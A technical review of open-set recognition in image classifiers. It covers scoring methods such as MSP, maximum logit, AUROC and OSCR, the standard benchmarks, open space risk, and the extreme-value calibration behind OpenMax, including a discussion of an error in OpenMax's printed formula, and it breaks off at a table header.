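# Open-set recognition: from extreme-value calibration to strong closed-set classifiers

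## The task of rejecting unknown classes and how it is scored

Open-set recognition (OSR) is the task of classifying inputs from the classes a model was trained on while rejecting inputs from any other class. An ordinary image classifier does only the first part. It distributes its confidence over a fixed list of labels, so it assigns one of them even to an image that fits none, sometimes with high confidence. Scheirer and colleagues formalized the problem in 2013, and for years afterwards most researchers addressed it with methods designed specifically for rejection. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) then reported in *Open-Set Recognition* that an ordinary classifier rejects unknown classes about as well as these specialized methods once it is accurate enough on its own classes. If that holds up, detecting unknown classes may be a by-product of classifying known ones well rather than a separate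 capability.

Suppose an ecologist trains a classifier on photographs of one region's moth species and uses it to identify moths caught on camera. Eventually the camera will photograph a species that was not in the training set. The classifier should answer "none of these", but Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CUBE* that a new species can share wing shape, texture and colour with one or two known ones, and the classifier may confidently assign it to one of them. Their work uses Open-Insect, an image benchmark for this problem. According to *TerraIncognita* (2025), another benchmark for species discovery, Open-Insect includes a test set of species that science has probably not yet described, so nobody could have supplied labels for them in advance.

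### The formal task

The set of known classes, C, contains the classes in the training data, and the set of unknown classes, U, contains those that appear only at test time. Each training example (x, y) pairs an input x with a label y in C. A test example's true class may be in C or in U. In the formulation of Vaze and colleagues, the model returns a probability for each known class, conditional on the input belonging to one of them, and a score S(x) for whether the input belongs to any known class. The user picks a threshold δ. When S(x) is above δ, the system outputs the most probable known class, and otherwise it outputs "unknown".

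The system does not have to tell one unknown class from another, so a new hawkmoth and a new beetle are both labeled "unknown". *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) explains that the task is hard because the set of known classes, C, is finite, while the set of unknown classes, U, is infinite. A developer can collect examples of some classes in U and train on them as negatives, which the paper calls "known unknowns", but these cover only a small part of U. The rest, the "unknown unknowns", first appear when the system is already in use.

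### Neighbouring tasks

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the wider task of flagging inputs that differ from the training data in any way, including image style and noise. If a known moth species is photographed through a dirty lens, an OSR system should still name it, but an OOD detector could reasonably flag it. The literature does not always make this distinction. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat the two as the same problem for ordinary classification, because most OOD work also looks for new classes. The differences they list are mostly in how researchers work. OSR researchers split one dataset into known and unknown classes, whereas OOD researchers treat one whole dataset as known and use other datasets as the unknowns. OSR researchers also discourage extra training data. OOD detection covers more kinds of problem, such as images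 with several labels.

What a score means depends a good deal on how researchers build the test. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tests models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, against "near" and "far" datasets. The near ones, such as CIFAR-100, contain different classes but look similar. The far ones, such as the handwritten digits of MNIST, look nothing like CIFAR photographs, so a detector can do well on them by picking up the difference in appearance alone. This helps much less when the known and unknown classes come from the same dataset, so a method's OOD score is a poor predictor of its OSR score.

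Anomaly detection treats all normal data as one group, so the detector needs no class labels and does not sort normal inputs into classes. In MVTec-AD, an industrial inspection benchmark that *OpenOOD* includes, the training images show defect-free products, and the test images also include products with scratches and other faults. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) describe one-class novelty detection as the extreme case of OSR, with a single known class.

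People also confuse OSR with the rejection of likely mistakes. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) distinguishes detecting inputs that the classifier will get wrong from detecting inputs that come from outside the training distribution. A blurred photograph of a listed moth may well deserve rejection because the classifier is likely to mislabel it, but an OSR evaluation counts that rejection as an error because the moth's true class is in C. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed one simple score for both tasks. On a ranking measure where 50% is chance, it achieved 93% at separating a CIFAR-10 network's right answers from its wrong ones, and 95% at separating CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes. Since the score tends to be low in both cases, you cannot tell from a low score whether an input is unfamiliar or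 merely hard.

### Two scores from one network

The neural networks in this literature mostly end in the same way. The last hidden layer produces a feature vector F(x), a list of activations that summarises the image. A final linear layer turns that vector into one raw score per known class, z_c = w_c · F(x) + b_c, where w_c and b_c are the learned weights and offset for class c. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function then converts them into probabilities that sum to one:

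p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k), with the sum running over all known classes k.

Hendrycks and Gimpel score each input by its maximum softmax probability (MSP), the largest of the p_c. A low value suggests an unknown class. The MSP is a poor measure of confidence. When they fed random noise to a network trained on MNIST digits, it averaged 91%. But rejection depends only on how the scores are ordered, and a randomly chosen digit had a higher MSP than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time.

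The maximum logit score (MLS) is the largest logit z_c, with no softmax applied. For three classes with logits (2, 0, 0), the MLS is 2 and the MSP is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0) + exp(0)), or about 7.39 / (7.39 + 1 + 1) = 0.79. Adding 8 to every logit gives (10, 8, 8) and raises the MLS to 10. The MSP stays at 0.79 because every term in the fraction is multiplied by exp(8), which cancels. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so the MSP doesn't reflect their overall level. That level may be informative, since inputs from unknown classes tend to produce shorter feature vectors.

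Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) gave a further reason to prefer the logit in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*. A classifier with hundreds of classes will have some that look nearly alike, and it can split its probability between them even when the image belongs to a known class. Suppose a photograph of a known moth species produces the logits (10, 10, 0) because another known species looks similar. Its MSP is 0.50, lower than the 0.79 for the unknown image with logits (2, 0, 0), so MSP wrongly ranks the moth as more likely to be unknown. MLS ranks the two images correctly because the moth's maximum logit is 10 and the unknown image's is 2.

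Their experiments mostly support this, though the results are uneven. For a network trained on the 365 scene categories of Places365, the average result on the ranking measure rose from 76.0% with MSP to 85.8% with the maximum logit. For ImageNet, which has a thousand object classes, it rose from 85.2% to 87.2%. On the smaller CIFAR-10, the two scores were nearly level, at 90.08% and 90.22%. Against one kind of random noise, however, the ImageNet network did better with MSP, by 89% to 79%. Much of the average gain came from noise, blobs and textures, which are very unlike a new class such as an unfamiliar moth. The comparison closest to OSR tested the Places365 network against scene categories outside its training set, and showed a modest gain, from 61% to 64%. Vaze and colleagues later applied the maximum logit to OSR itself.

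### Ranking known above unknown: AUROC

A working system needs a threshold, but a fair comparison between scores should not depend on one. Nobody knows at training time how rare or common unknown inputs will be. For this reason, *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images* (Neal, Olson and colleagues, 2018), the source of the field's usual test suite, reports the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the ranking measure used for the percentages above. The curve plots the share of known inputs the system accepts against the share of unknown inputs it accepts as the threshold is lowered. The area under it equals the probability that a random known input scores higher than a random unknown one. Perfect separation gives 100%, and chance gives 50%.

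Suppose three known inputs score 9, 7 and 4, and two unknown inputs score 5 and 3. This gives six pairs of one known and one unknown input. The 9 and the 7 are higher than both unknown scores, while the 4 is higher than the 3 but lower than the 5. The known input therefore scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Squaring all five scores would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on their order.

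A classifier with a high AUROC can still accept many unknown inputs. When Tan and colleagues tested their insect classifier on unknown species from a separate source, Barro Colorado Island, it had an AUROC of 96.1% and a false positive rate of 16.1% at a 95% true positive rate. Under the usual convention that known insects are the positive class, a threshold that accepts 95% of them also accepts about one in six unknown insects. If unknown insects greatly outnumber known ones at the camera, there could be more of these errors than correct records. Hendrycks and Gimpel had already cautioned that AUROC is not ideal when one group is far more common than the other.

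### Counting the label as well: OSCR

AUROC also ignores whether the accepted inputs get the right names. A system could accept every known moth, reject every unknown one, mislabel half of what it accepted, and still score 100%. To close this gap Dhamija and colleagues introduced the open-set classification rate (OSCR), a curve built from two quantities at each threshold θ:

- The correct classification rate, CCR(θ), is the share of known test inputs whose top class is the true one and whose score is above θ.
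- The false positive rate, FPR(θ), is the share of unknown test inputs whose score is at or above θ, whichever known class they land in.

The curve plots CCR against FPR as θ falls. At the lowest θ the system rejects nothing, and CCR equals closed-set accuracy, the share of known-class test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Later papers often summarize the curve by the area under it and call that number OSCR.

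If the classifier in the five-input example gives the known input with score 7 the wrong label, the AUROC stays at 0.83. The OSCR area counts a pair only if the known input outscores the unknown one and has the right label. The known input scoring 9 contributes two pairs, the one scoring 7 contributes none, and the one scoring 4 contributes one, so the area is 3/6, or 0.50. Even a perfect ranking would give an area of only 0.67, because only two of the three known inputs have correct labels.

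The choice of measure can change which method wins. On the easier unknown classes in the ImageNet test that Vaze and colleagues built, ARPL+, a purpose-built OSR method, had an AUROC of 79.3%, against 78.7% for a plain classifier with MLS. The plain classifier was slightly more accurate on the known classes and had the higher OSCR, 67.0% to 66.3%. Gaps this small do little to settle which system is better.

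Individual points on the curve can reveal weaknesses that either area hides. Dhamija and colleagues trained an ordinary softmax network on MNIST digits and used Devanagari characters as the unknown classes. With a threshold that let through 10% of the Devanagari characters, the network accepted and correctly classified 90% of the digits. When the threshold let through only 1% of the characters, that figure fell to 8%, and at 0.1% it was zero. The network is therefore usable if an application can tolerate accepting one in ten unknown inputs, but not if the limit is one in a hundred.

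### The standard small benchmarks

Most OSR papers report results on a suite that Neal and colleagues assembled from existing image datasets. Each benchmark in the suite withholds some classes during training and uses them as the unknowns at test time. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, SVHN of house numbers cropped from street photographs, and CIFAR-10 of ten everyday object and animal classes. For each of these three, six randomly chosen classes are known and the other four are unknown. CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 use four non-animal classes from CIFAR-10 as the known classes and, respectively, 10 and 50 animal classes from CIFAR-100 as the unknowns. TinyImageNet, a low-resolution, 200-class subset of ImageNet, has 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones. Each result is an average over five random splits.

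| Benchmark | Known classes | Unknown classes | AUROC of a plain MSP threshold in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 | 4 | 97.8% |
| SVHN | 6 | 4 | 88.6% |
| CIFAR10 | 6 | 4 | 67.7% |
| CIFAR+10 | 4 | 10 | 81.6% |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 | 50 | 80.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | 180 | 57.7% |

Descriptions of the suite are not always reliable. *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (Sun and Dong, 2023) lists all ten CIFAR10 classes as known in CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, but the original suite uses only four.

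Scores also depend on the split between known and unknown classes. On CIFAR10, the plain threshold's AUROC had a standard deviation of 3.8 points across the five splits, while Neal and colleagues' new method beat it by 2.2 points on average. If two papers drew different splits, the difference between their scores could easily be due to chance.

The number of unknown classes is also a poor guide to how hard a benchmark is. The usual measure, "openness", is 1 − √(K/M), where K is the number of known classes and M is the number of all classes in the test. Openness is 0.73 for CIFAR+50 and 0.68 for TinyImageNet, which suggests that CIFAR+50 is slightly harder, but the plain threshold scored almost 23 points higher on it. CIFAR+50 is easier because it involves telling animals from vehicles, while TinyImageNet involves telling 180 assorted classes from 20 others.

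In 2018 the plain threshold scored not far above chance on CIFAR10 and TinyImageNet, which left plenty of room for improvement. By 2022, a method with a vision transformer, a newer type of network, had reached 95.2% on TinyImageNet and at least 96% on the other five benchmarks in Sun and Dong's tables. Sun and Dong describe the recent results as nearly saturated and call for tests with more classes, sharper images and harder unknowns.

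## Open space risk: the demand for bounded acceptance regions

The weak results of the plain threshold in 2018 fitted an earlier theory. In *Toward Open Set Recognition*, Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013) argued that ordinary classifiers accept inputs from far too large a region. Their main example was the support vector machine (SVM), a standard image classifier at the time. A linear SVM separates one class from the others with a flat boundary and accepts everything on one side, however far an input lies from any training example. If the boundary separates dogs from birds and frogs, a raccoon can land on the dog side because nothing limits how far that side extends. They call the region far from all known data "open space" and argue that a classifier has no good basis for assigning labels there.

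### Measuring the risk

Scheirer and colleagues define open space risk for one known class at a time. Let f(x) be 1 where the system accepts an input x as a member of the class, and 0 where it does not. The risk is

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_{S_o} f(x) dx

where O is open space and S_o is a large ball that contains both O and the class's training examples. The top integral is the volume of open space that the system accepts, and the bottom one is the volume of everything it accepts. The ratio is therefore the share of the accepted region that lies far from any training data.

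Suppose the only feature is wingspan, and the training examples of one moth species measure 38, 40 and 42 mm. Any value within 2 mm of an example counts as near, so the near region runs from 36 to 44 mm, and S_o runs from 0 to 80 mm. A classifier that accepts everything above 35 mm accepts 45 mm of this range, of which 37 mm is open space, so its risk is 37/45, or 0.82. A classifier that accepts only 35 to 45 mm has a risk of 2/10, or 0.20. Extending S_o to 440 mm raises the first classifier's risk to 0.98 and leaves the second's at 0.20.

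The formula uses volume because nobody knows how unknown classes are distributed. Scheirer and colleagues have no reason to favour any label in open space, so they treat all labels there as equally likely. A uniform distribution cannot cover an infinite space, so the formula uses a finite ball. Open space risk is therefore not an error rate, since a classifier could accept a large empty region and make no mistakes if no input ever came from it.

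Training then has two goals, and the paper defines OSR as the search for the function f that minimises their sum:

R_O(f) + λ_r R_E(f)

R_E is the empirical risk, the error on training examples of the class and of the other known classes, and the constant λ_r sets its weight. Minimising R_E alone allows the SVM's unbounded half-space, while minimising R_O alone favours a region around the training examples so small that it would exclude most new members of the class.

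### Which distance, in which space

Scheirer and colleagues call their formula only one theoretical possibility, and they do not specify what distance counts as "far". According to the review *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020), a follow-up paper defined open space as what remains of S_o after removing a ball of radius r around each training example. Someone still has to choose r, and if it were 5 mm in the wingspan example, the near region would run from 33 to 47 mm. The classifier that accepts 35 to 45 mm would then have no open space risk.

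Bendale and Boult (2015) point out in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* that the definition also specifies neither the distance nor the space in which to measure it. They argue for measuring distance on a network's activations rather than on pixels. An adversarial image differs almost invisibly from a real photograph, so the two are close in pixel space even when the network assigns them to completely different classes. The hope is that some layer of the network places such images far from the training data.

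A bound on open space risk in one space does not always hold in another. *Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2014) proves that if a system has zero open space risk after a linear projection to fewer dimensions, it also has zero risk in the original space. But any risk above zero can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions dropped. The proof does not cover the mapping from pixels to a deep network's features, because that mapping is not linear.

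*One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition* (2020) goes further and removes the balls from the definition, on the grounds that they suit only a few shallow models. It counts an accepted point as open space if its activation is lower than that of the known training examples, with some margin. An input with a very high activation is therefore never in open space, no matter how far it lies from the data, which gives up much of what the original definition required.

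### Acceptance that fades with distance

Scheirer, Jain and Boult (2014), in *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition*, proposed the compact abating probability (CAP) model as a general way to keep the accepted region bounded. In a CAP model, the probability of class membership falls, or "abates", as an input moves away from the known data. A simple example is exp(−d²), where d is the distance to the nearest training example of the class. With a threshold of 0.1, the model accepts only inputs within about 1.5 units of a training example. The accepted region is then a finite collection of balls, and raising the threshold shrinks them until none extends into open space.

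Bendale and Boult's 2014 paper extends this to weighted sums of such functions, as long as no weight is negative. The theorem guarantees that a threshold with zero open space risk exists, but the paper warns that at this threshold "there may be minimal or no generalization ability". The paper's own system accepts an input if it is close enough to the average of a class, and sets its threshold by testing on a mixture of known classes and classes held out as unknowns.

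The first method designed around open space risk, the 1-vs-set machine of Scheirer and colleagues, came before the CAP model. It adds a second plane parallel to the SVM's boundary and accepts only inputs in the slab between them. Training starts with planes that just enclose the class's examples, then moves them in or out to balance the slab's width against errors on the training data. In tests that trained on images from Caltech 256 and drew the negatives from ImageNet, the machine scored significantly higher than ordinary linear SVMs in all but one comparison.

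The theoretical case for the slab is weaker. Scheirer and colleagues put a ball of radius r_y around the training data and a much larger ball of radius r_o around that, and count everything between the two as open space. In d dimensions, the risk of a half-space is about 1 − (r_y/r_o)^d, which is 0.99 in two dimensions if the outer ball is ten times as wide. They give the slab a risk of zero because a slab of fixed thickness fills a share of the outer ball that shrinks to zero as the ball grows. But that calculation divides by the volume of the whole ball, whereas their definition divides by the accepted volume. Under the definition, the slab's risk also approaches 1 in two or more dimensions, because the slab extends infinitely sideways and nearly all of it is far from the data. *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) also notes that the slab occupies infinite space.

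The Weibull-calibrated SVM (W-SVM), which Scheirer, Jain and Boult introduced along with the CAP model, bounds the acceptance region on every side. A one-class SVM, trained only on members of the class, first rejects inputs too far from them. A second SVM, trained to separate the class from the other known classes, then scores the remaining inputs. Weibull distributions, a tool from extreme value theory (the statistics of the largest or smallest values in a sample), turn these scores into probabilities. UCCS's *Open Vision*, a project page from Boult's laboratory, describes the W-SVM as generally more accurate than the group's simpler alternative but requiring more computation.

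### Why softmax fails the demand

Take a linear classifier with two features, x_1 and x_2, and two known classes, A and B. Its logits are z_A = x_1 and z_B = x_2. The training examples cluster around (2, 0) for A and around (0, 2) for B. The softmax probability of A is

p_A = exp(x_1) / (exp(x_1) + exp(x_2)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x_1 − x_2)))

The softmax probability of class A is 0.88 at the class centre, (2, 0). It rises to 0.98 at (4, 0) and 0.99995 at (10, 0), and tends to 1 as the input moves further in that direction. An input far outside the cluster therefore gets a higher score than a typical member of the class. A threshold of 0.88 accepts as A every point where x_1 exceeds x_2 by about 2 or more, which is a half-plane like the SVM's. The classifier rejects only a strip along the diagonal, where the two classes nearly tie. The maximum logit has the same problem, rising from 2 at the centre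 of A to 10 at (10, 0).

Softmax can make the acceptance region unbounded even in a classifier that uses distances. Bendale and Boult's 2014 paper considers a model that gives each class a score of exp(−d/2), where d is the distance to the class average, then divides by the sum of the scores. An input at distances 100 and 110 from two class averages is far from both, but its probability for the nearer class is 1 / (1 + exp(−5)), or 0.993, because the division keeps only the difference between the distances. In Bendale and Boult's tests on ImageNet data, thresholding this probability did about as badly as having no rejection at all. Their own method, which thresholds the distance itself, did much better.

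*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a similar result for deep ReLU networks, whose hidden units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and inside each one its logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant, Vx + a.

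As an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, αx eventually enters one region and stays there, because the regions are convex and finite in number. From then on, the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is row k of V. The constants a_k stay the same while the gaps between the other terms grow in proportion to α, so the softmax probability of the class with the largest v_k · x tends to 1. This holds for almost every x, provided no two rows of V are identical, a condition the paper describes as very weak. The proof does not depend on classification accuracy, so a more accurate ReLU network has the same property.

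The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. Hein and colleagues tested how much this limit helps by multiplying the pixel values of random noise images until a network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then forced the pixels back into the valid range, and the CIFAR-10 network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images.

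Other designs avoid the problem. Hein and colleagues also prove that in radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near particular training points, confidence evens out across the classes far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds one extra class to a ReLU network and proves that this class comes to dominate far from the data. The theorem also doesn't cover networks with layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activations to a fixed mean and spread. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) argues that one such layer is enough to keep outputs stable. Stable outputs can still be overconfident, since a gap of 10 between two logits already gives a probability of 0.99995.

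### Does rejection need its own mechanism?

Together these results make up the classic argument for treating rejection as a separate problem:

1. A system should not accept inputs far from its training data, because it has no evidence about what they are.
2. A threshold on softmax probability accepts an unbounded region, including inputs arbitrarily far away.
3. Training the classifier to higher accuracy on its known classes does not change this.
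4. Inputs from unknown classes lie far from the training data in the space where the system measures distance.

The system therefore needs a component whose score falls with distance. Bendale and Boult propose OpenMax, a replacement for softmax, and prove that it limits open space risk in logit space.

The claims about softmax and accuracy hold for ReLU networks with unbounded inputs. But they concern the shape of the accepted region, and a new moth species causes an error only if it falls inside that region. Without the claim about where unknown classes lie, the argument justifies rejecting unusual inputs but gives no reason to expect that doing so will catch new classes.

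That claim often fails. Bendale and Boult report that OpenMax is unlikely to reject an unknown class that is only a fine-grained variant of a known one, such as another type of shark. For such cases they keep an ordinary confidence threshold alongside the distance test. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that some extreme training examples lie closer to inputs from similar-looking unknown datasets than to the rest of the training data. A distance test may well accept unknown inputs near those examples.

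Changing the distance measure may not solve this. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that a network trained only on known classes may not learn the features that distinguish unknown inputs, and that the best distance measure depends on which unknowns appear. If wing colour is enough to separate the known moths, training does little to make the network encode wing shape. The network could then map a new species with a familiar colour and an unfamiliar shape to the middle of a known class.

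Hein and colleagues tested this more directly by training networks to spread their confidence evenly over all classes on noise images, including noise altered to provoke high confidence. For a CIFAR-10 network, this raised the AUROC against noise from 82.7% to 100% and against SVHN house numbers from 85.0% to 98.1%. Against the similar-looking CIFAR-100, the AUROC fell slightly, from 85.6% to 85.2%. A digit network improved a little against handwritten letters, from 88.3% to 91.2%. Lowering confidence far from the data helped much more with inputs that look different from the known classes than with new classes that resemble them.

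An unbounded acceptance region may also do little harm, because unknown inputs tend to gather near the centre of feature space rather than far out along a class direction. In the two-class example, an unknown input at (0.5, 0.3) has a softmax probability of only 0.55, so the threshold of 0.88 rejects it. Bendale and Boult's comparison of distances also suggests that the harm is small. Cosine distance compares only the directions of two vectors, so (2, 0) and (2000, 0) are at distance zero and the accepted region has no outer limit. OpenMax still did only marginally worse with it than with the combined distance they preferred.

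The case for a bounded region is stronger when someone searches for inputs that the network will wrongly accept. Hein and colleagues started from noise images and looked for small pixel changes that raised a network's confidence. The resulting images still looked nothing like CIFAR-10 images, but the ordinary CIFAR-10 network was on average 100% confident on them. Its AUROC was 3.5%, which means it was nearly always more confident on these images than on real test images. With the added training on noise, the AUROC was 99.9%.

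## OpenMax and the extreme-value fit

OpenMax adds an "unknown" output to a trained classifier without retraining it. Bendale and Boult designed it to produce a score that falls as an input moves away from the training data, as the classic argument requires. For each known class, OpenMax measures how far the training images lie from their average. If a new image lies farther from that average than nearly all of them, OpenMax moves most of the image's score for that class to "unknown". To judge when a distance is too large, Bendale and Boult model the most extreme members of each class using extreme value theory (EVT).

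### The extreme value theorem

Suppose an ecologist runs a moth trap for many nights and writes down only the largest wingspan from each night. These nightly maxima have a distribution of their own, and the extreme value theorem describes its shape when each night's catch is large. Let M_n be the largest of n independent values from the same distribution. Suppose also that there are constants a_n > 0 and b_n for which

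P((M_n − b_n) / a_n ≤ x) → G(x) as n → ∞

and that G is not concentrated on a single value. Then G belongs to one of three families, called Gumbel, Fréchet and reversed Weibull. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2010), in *Meta-Recognition*, compare this to the central limit theorem, which does the same job for averages. In both cases you can know the shape of the limit without knowing the distribution of the original data.

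The family depends on how the largest values behave. Heavy tails, where very large values keep turning up, give a Fréchet limit. Thinner tails, such as that of the normal distribution, give a Gumbel limit. Values with a fixed upper bound, as wingspans presumably have, usually give a reversed Weibull. The ordinary Weibull is its mirror image and describes the smallest of many values that have a lower bound. Scheirer and colleagues choose the Weibull for recognition because most recognition systems produce scores that are bounded above and below. Boundedness supports this choice but doesn't prove it correct, since some bounded distributions have a Gumbel limit.

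The theorem assumes that the values are independent, that they share one distribution, and that n is large. Scheirer and colleagues replace independence with the weaker assumption that the values are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. The result is then at most a mixture of extreme value distributions. They also warn that looking at the tail of a dataset is "not sufficient to make this an extreme value problem". The theorem applies to the maxima of many samples, not to the 20 largest values in a single sample.

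### Meta-recognition

Scheirer, Boult and colleagues first used the theorem to predict when a recognition system is wrong, which they call meta-recognition. A second system uses the first one's scores to estimate whether that system's answer is correct, and can then trigger a response such as collecting more data or asking a human operator.

Take a system that compares a photograph of a face with a gallery of known people and gives each person a similarity score. At most one of these people is the right match. One photograph therefore gives too little data to model what a correct score looks like, but it gives plenty of data on wrong ones. The method is short:

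1. Sort the scores and keep the n largest.
2. Set the top score aside and fit a Weibull distribution to the others.
3. If the top score is an outlier under that fit, predict that the match is correct. Otherwise predict that it is wrong.

A correct match should score well above the best wrong matches. If the top score is in the range expected of the best wrong matches, the system has probably failed.

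To connect this with the theorem, Scheirer and colleagues imagine dividing the gallery into many groups. The best score in each group is a maximum, and the highest scores overall are likely to be the maxima of their groups. In a test on 1,204 face-matching attempts, the recognition algorithm got 935 right. The method's equal error rate, measured at the setting where it wrongly predicts success as often as it wrongly predicts failure, was about 10%, compared with 20% for a plain threshold on the top score. A cut-off of 1 − 10⁻⁸ often gave good results, which suggests that the fitted values are useful for ranking answers but are not literal probabilities.

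### Fitting a model to each class

The face-matching method fits a Weibull distribution to wrong scores, so the right score should appear as an outlier. OpenMax instead fits the distribution to correctly classified examples and treats an outlier as a candidate for rejection.

OpenMax works on the vector of logits, which Bendale and Boult call the activation vector, and treats the whole vector as a pattern. A photograph of a hammerhead shark produces a high logit for "hammerhead", fairly high logits for other sharks and for whales, and low ones for birds and baseballs. An image artificially constructed to get a high hammerhead score will usually have the wrong logits for the related classes, so its activation vector lies far from those of real hammerheads.

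The preparation takes three steps.

1. Run the training images through the network and keep those it classifies correctly. For each class j, average their activation vectors to get the mean activation vector μ_j.
2. Measure the distance d from each of these images to its class mean.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution to the 20 largest distances in each class. The number of distances in the fit is called the tail size.

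The notes to Bendale and Boult's released code, *OSDN*, give the example of an ImageNet class with 1,300 training images. The network classified 1,224 of them correctly, and OpenMax computes the mean and the distances from only those. The network processes ten crops of every image, and OpenMax keeps a separate mean and fit for each crop. The distance is a weighted combination of Euclidean and cosine distance. Hassen and Chan's reimplementation, *OpenNet* (2020), divides the Euclidean distance by 200 and adds the cosine distance.

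The fit gives each class a function

F_j(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ_j) / λ_j)^κ_j)

for distances above τ_j, and zero below. The parameter τ_j sets where the curve starts, λ_j how widely it spreads, and κ_j its shape. With τ = 10, λ = 2 and κ = 2, for example, the Weibull value is 0 for any distance up to 10. It is 0.22 at a distance of 11, 0.63 at 12 and 0.98 at 14. Each class needs its own curve because the activation vectors of some classes are more spread out than those of others.

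Bendale and Boult describe F_j(d) as the probability that an input is an outlier for class j. This differs from the probability that the input comes from an unknown class, which also depends on how common unknown inputs are and where they fall. In the example class, a Weibull value of 0.5 means the input lies farther out than about half of the 20 most distant images, and so farther out than about 99.2% of all 1,224 images.

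The theoretical support for this fit is weaker than for meta-recognition. The 20 distances are the largest values in one sample, and the usual limiting distribution for values above a high cut-off is the generalized Pareto, not the Weibull. If the distances have an upper bound, the theorem also points to a reversed Weibull for their maxima, which ends at that bound, whereas F_j has no end point. This second mismatch may not matter much, because when Scheirer and colleagues compared the options on face-matching scores, the Weibull and the reversed Weibull performed about equally well, and both did better than a general formula that covers all three families.

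Another argument for the Weibull does not involve extremes. *The Distribution Family of Similarity Distances* shows that distances from one feature vector to others follow a Weibull distribution if the feature values are correlated and not identically distributed. However, this result applies to all the distances, while OpenMax fits only the largest.

A more practical worry is that the distances come from training images. The network in the example classified 94% of that class's training images correctly, but only 57.1% of new images across all classes. Comparing one class with an average is rough, but the gap is large. New images of a known class probably lie farther from the mean than its training images did. If so, OpenMax will overestimate how unusual they are.

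### From distance to "unknown"

For each new image, OpenMax takes the activation vector v, which has one entry v_j for each of the N known classes, and proceeds as follows.

1. Sort the classes by logit and select the top α. Bendale and Boult use α = 10.
2. Give the class in position i a rank weight r_i = (α + 1 − i)/α. With ten classes, these weights run from 1 for the top class down to 0.1 for the tenth.
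3. For each selected class, compute the distance d_j from v to μ_j and then the multiplier ω_j = 1 − r_i F_j(d_j). All other classes have ω_j = 1.
4. Multiply each activation by its multiplier, so that the revised activation is v̂_j = ω_j v_j.
5. Add up everything that step 4 removed and assign it to "unknown", which has index 0: v̂_0 = Σ_j v_j(1 − ω_j).
6. Apply softmax to all N + 1 revised activations.
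7. Reject the input if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold ε.

The value v̂_0 is called a pseudo-activation because no unit in the network computes it. Step 5 keeps the total activation constant. The rank weights reflect Bendale and Boult's expectation that distance is informative only for the few classes the network ranks highest.

Step 7 contains two tests. The first detects inputs that are far from the classes they seem to belong to, and the second applies the ordinary confidence threshold to the new probabilities. For comparisons that need a single ranking score, *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.openmax.torch*, from the pytorch-ood library of detection methods, uses the pseudo-activation itself.

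### An error in the printed formula

The multiplier in step 3 is not the one in the paper. Bendale and Boult print it as

ω = 1 − ((α − i)/α) · exp(−(‖x − τ‖ / λ)^κ)

The exponential shrinks towards zero as the distance grows, so ω approaches 1 and the class keeps its activation. For a typical member of the class, the exponential is close to 1, and with α = 10 the top class loses about 90% of its activation. The formula therefore penalises inputs for being close to the class mean, the reverse of the stated purpose. The surrounding text correctly applies the Weibull distribution function F to the distance between the input and μ, but the printed exponential is 1 − F and omits μ.

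The version Bendale and Boult published in 2016 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, has the same problem as the preprint. The released code instead multiplies each score by 1 minus the product of the Weibull value and the rank weight, according to the line users quote in a GitHub discussion, singhharmeet's *Unable to reproduce the result* (2017). Two users in that thread proposed changing the code to match the paper. A third replied that the mistake was in the paper, and the method's purpose supports that reading. Hassen and Chan also use the form in the code, along with the rank weights in step 2. The printed rank weights, (α − i)/α, are slightly lower and leave the last selected class unrevised.

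For example, a network with three known classes might produce the activations (8, 5, 1). Ordinary softmax gives class 1 a probability of 95%. OpenMax revises the top two activations, so the rank weights are 1 and 0.5.

Suppose the input is far from both class means, with Weibull values of 0.9 and 0.6. The multipliers are 1 − 1 × 0.9 = 0.1 for class 1 and 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7 for class 2, so the revised activations are (0.8, 3.5, 1). The activation for class 1 has fallen by 7.2 and that for class 2 by 1.5, and the total, 8.7, becomes the activation for "unknown". After the new softmax, "unknown" has a probability of about 99%.

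Now suppose the input is a typical member of class 1, with a Weibull value of 0.05, and everything else stays the same. Class 1 keeps 7.6 of its 8 units, and "unknown" receives only 0.4 + 1.5 = 1.9. The probability of class 1 is then about 98%, which is higher than its softmax probability because class 2, its main competitor, has lost part of its activation.

With the same rank weights, the printed formula gives the opposite decisions:

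| Weibull value for class 1 | Softmax | OpenMax as in the code | OpenMax as printed |
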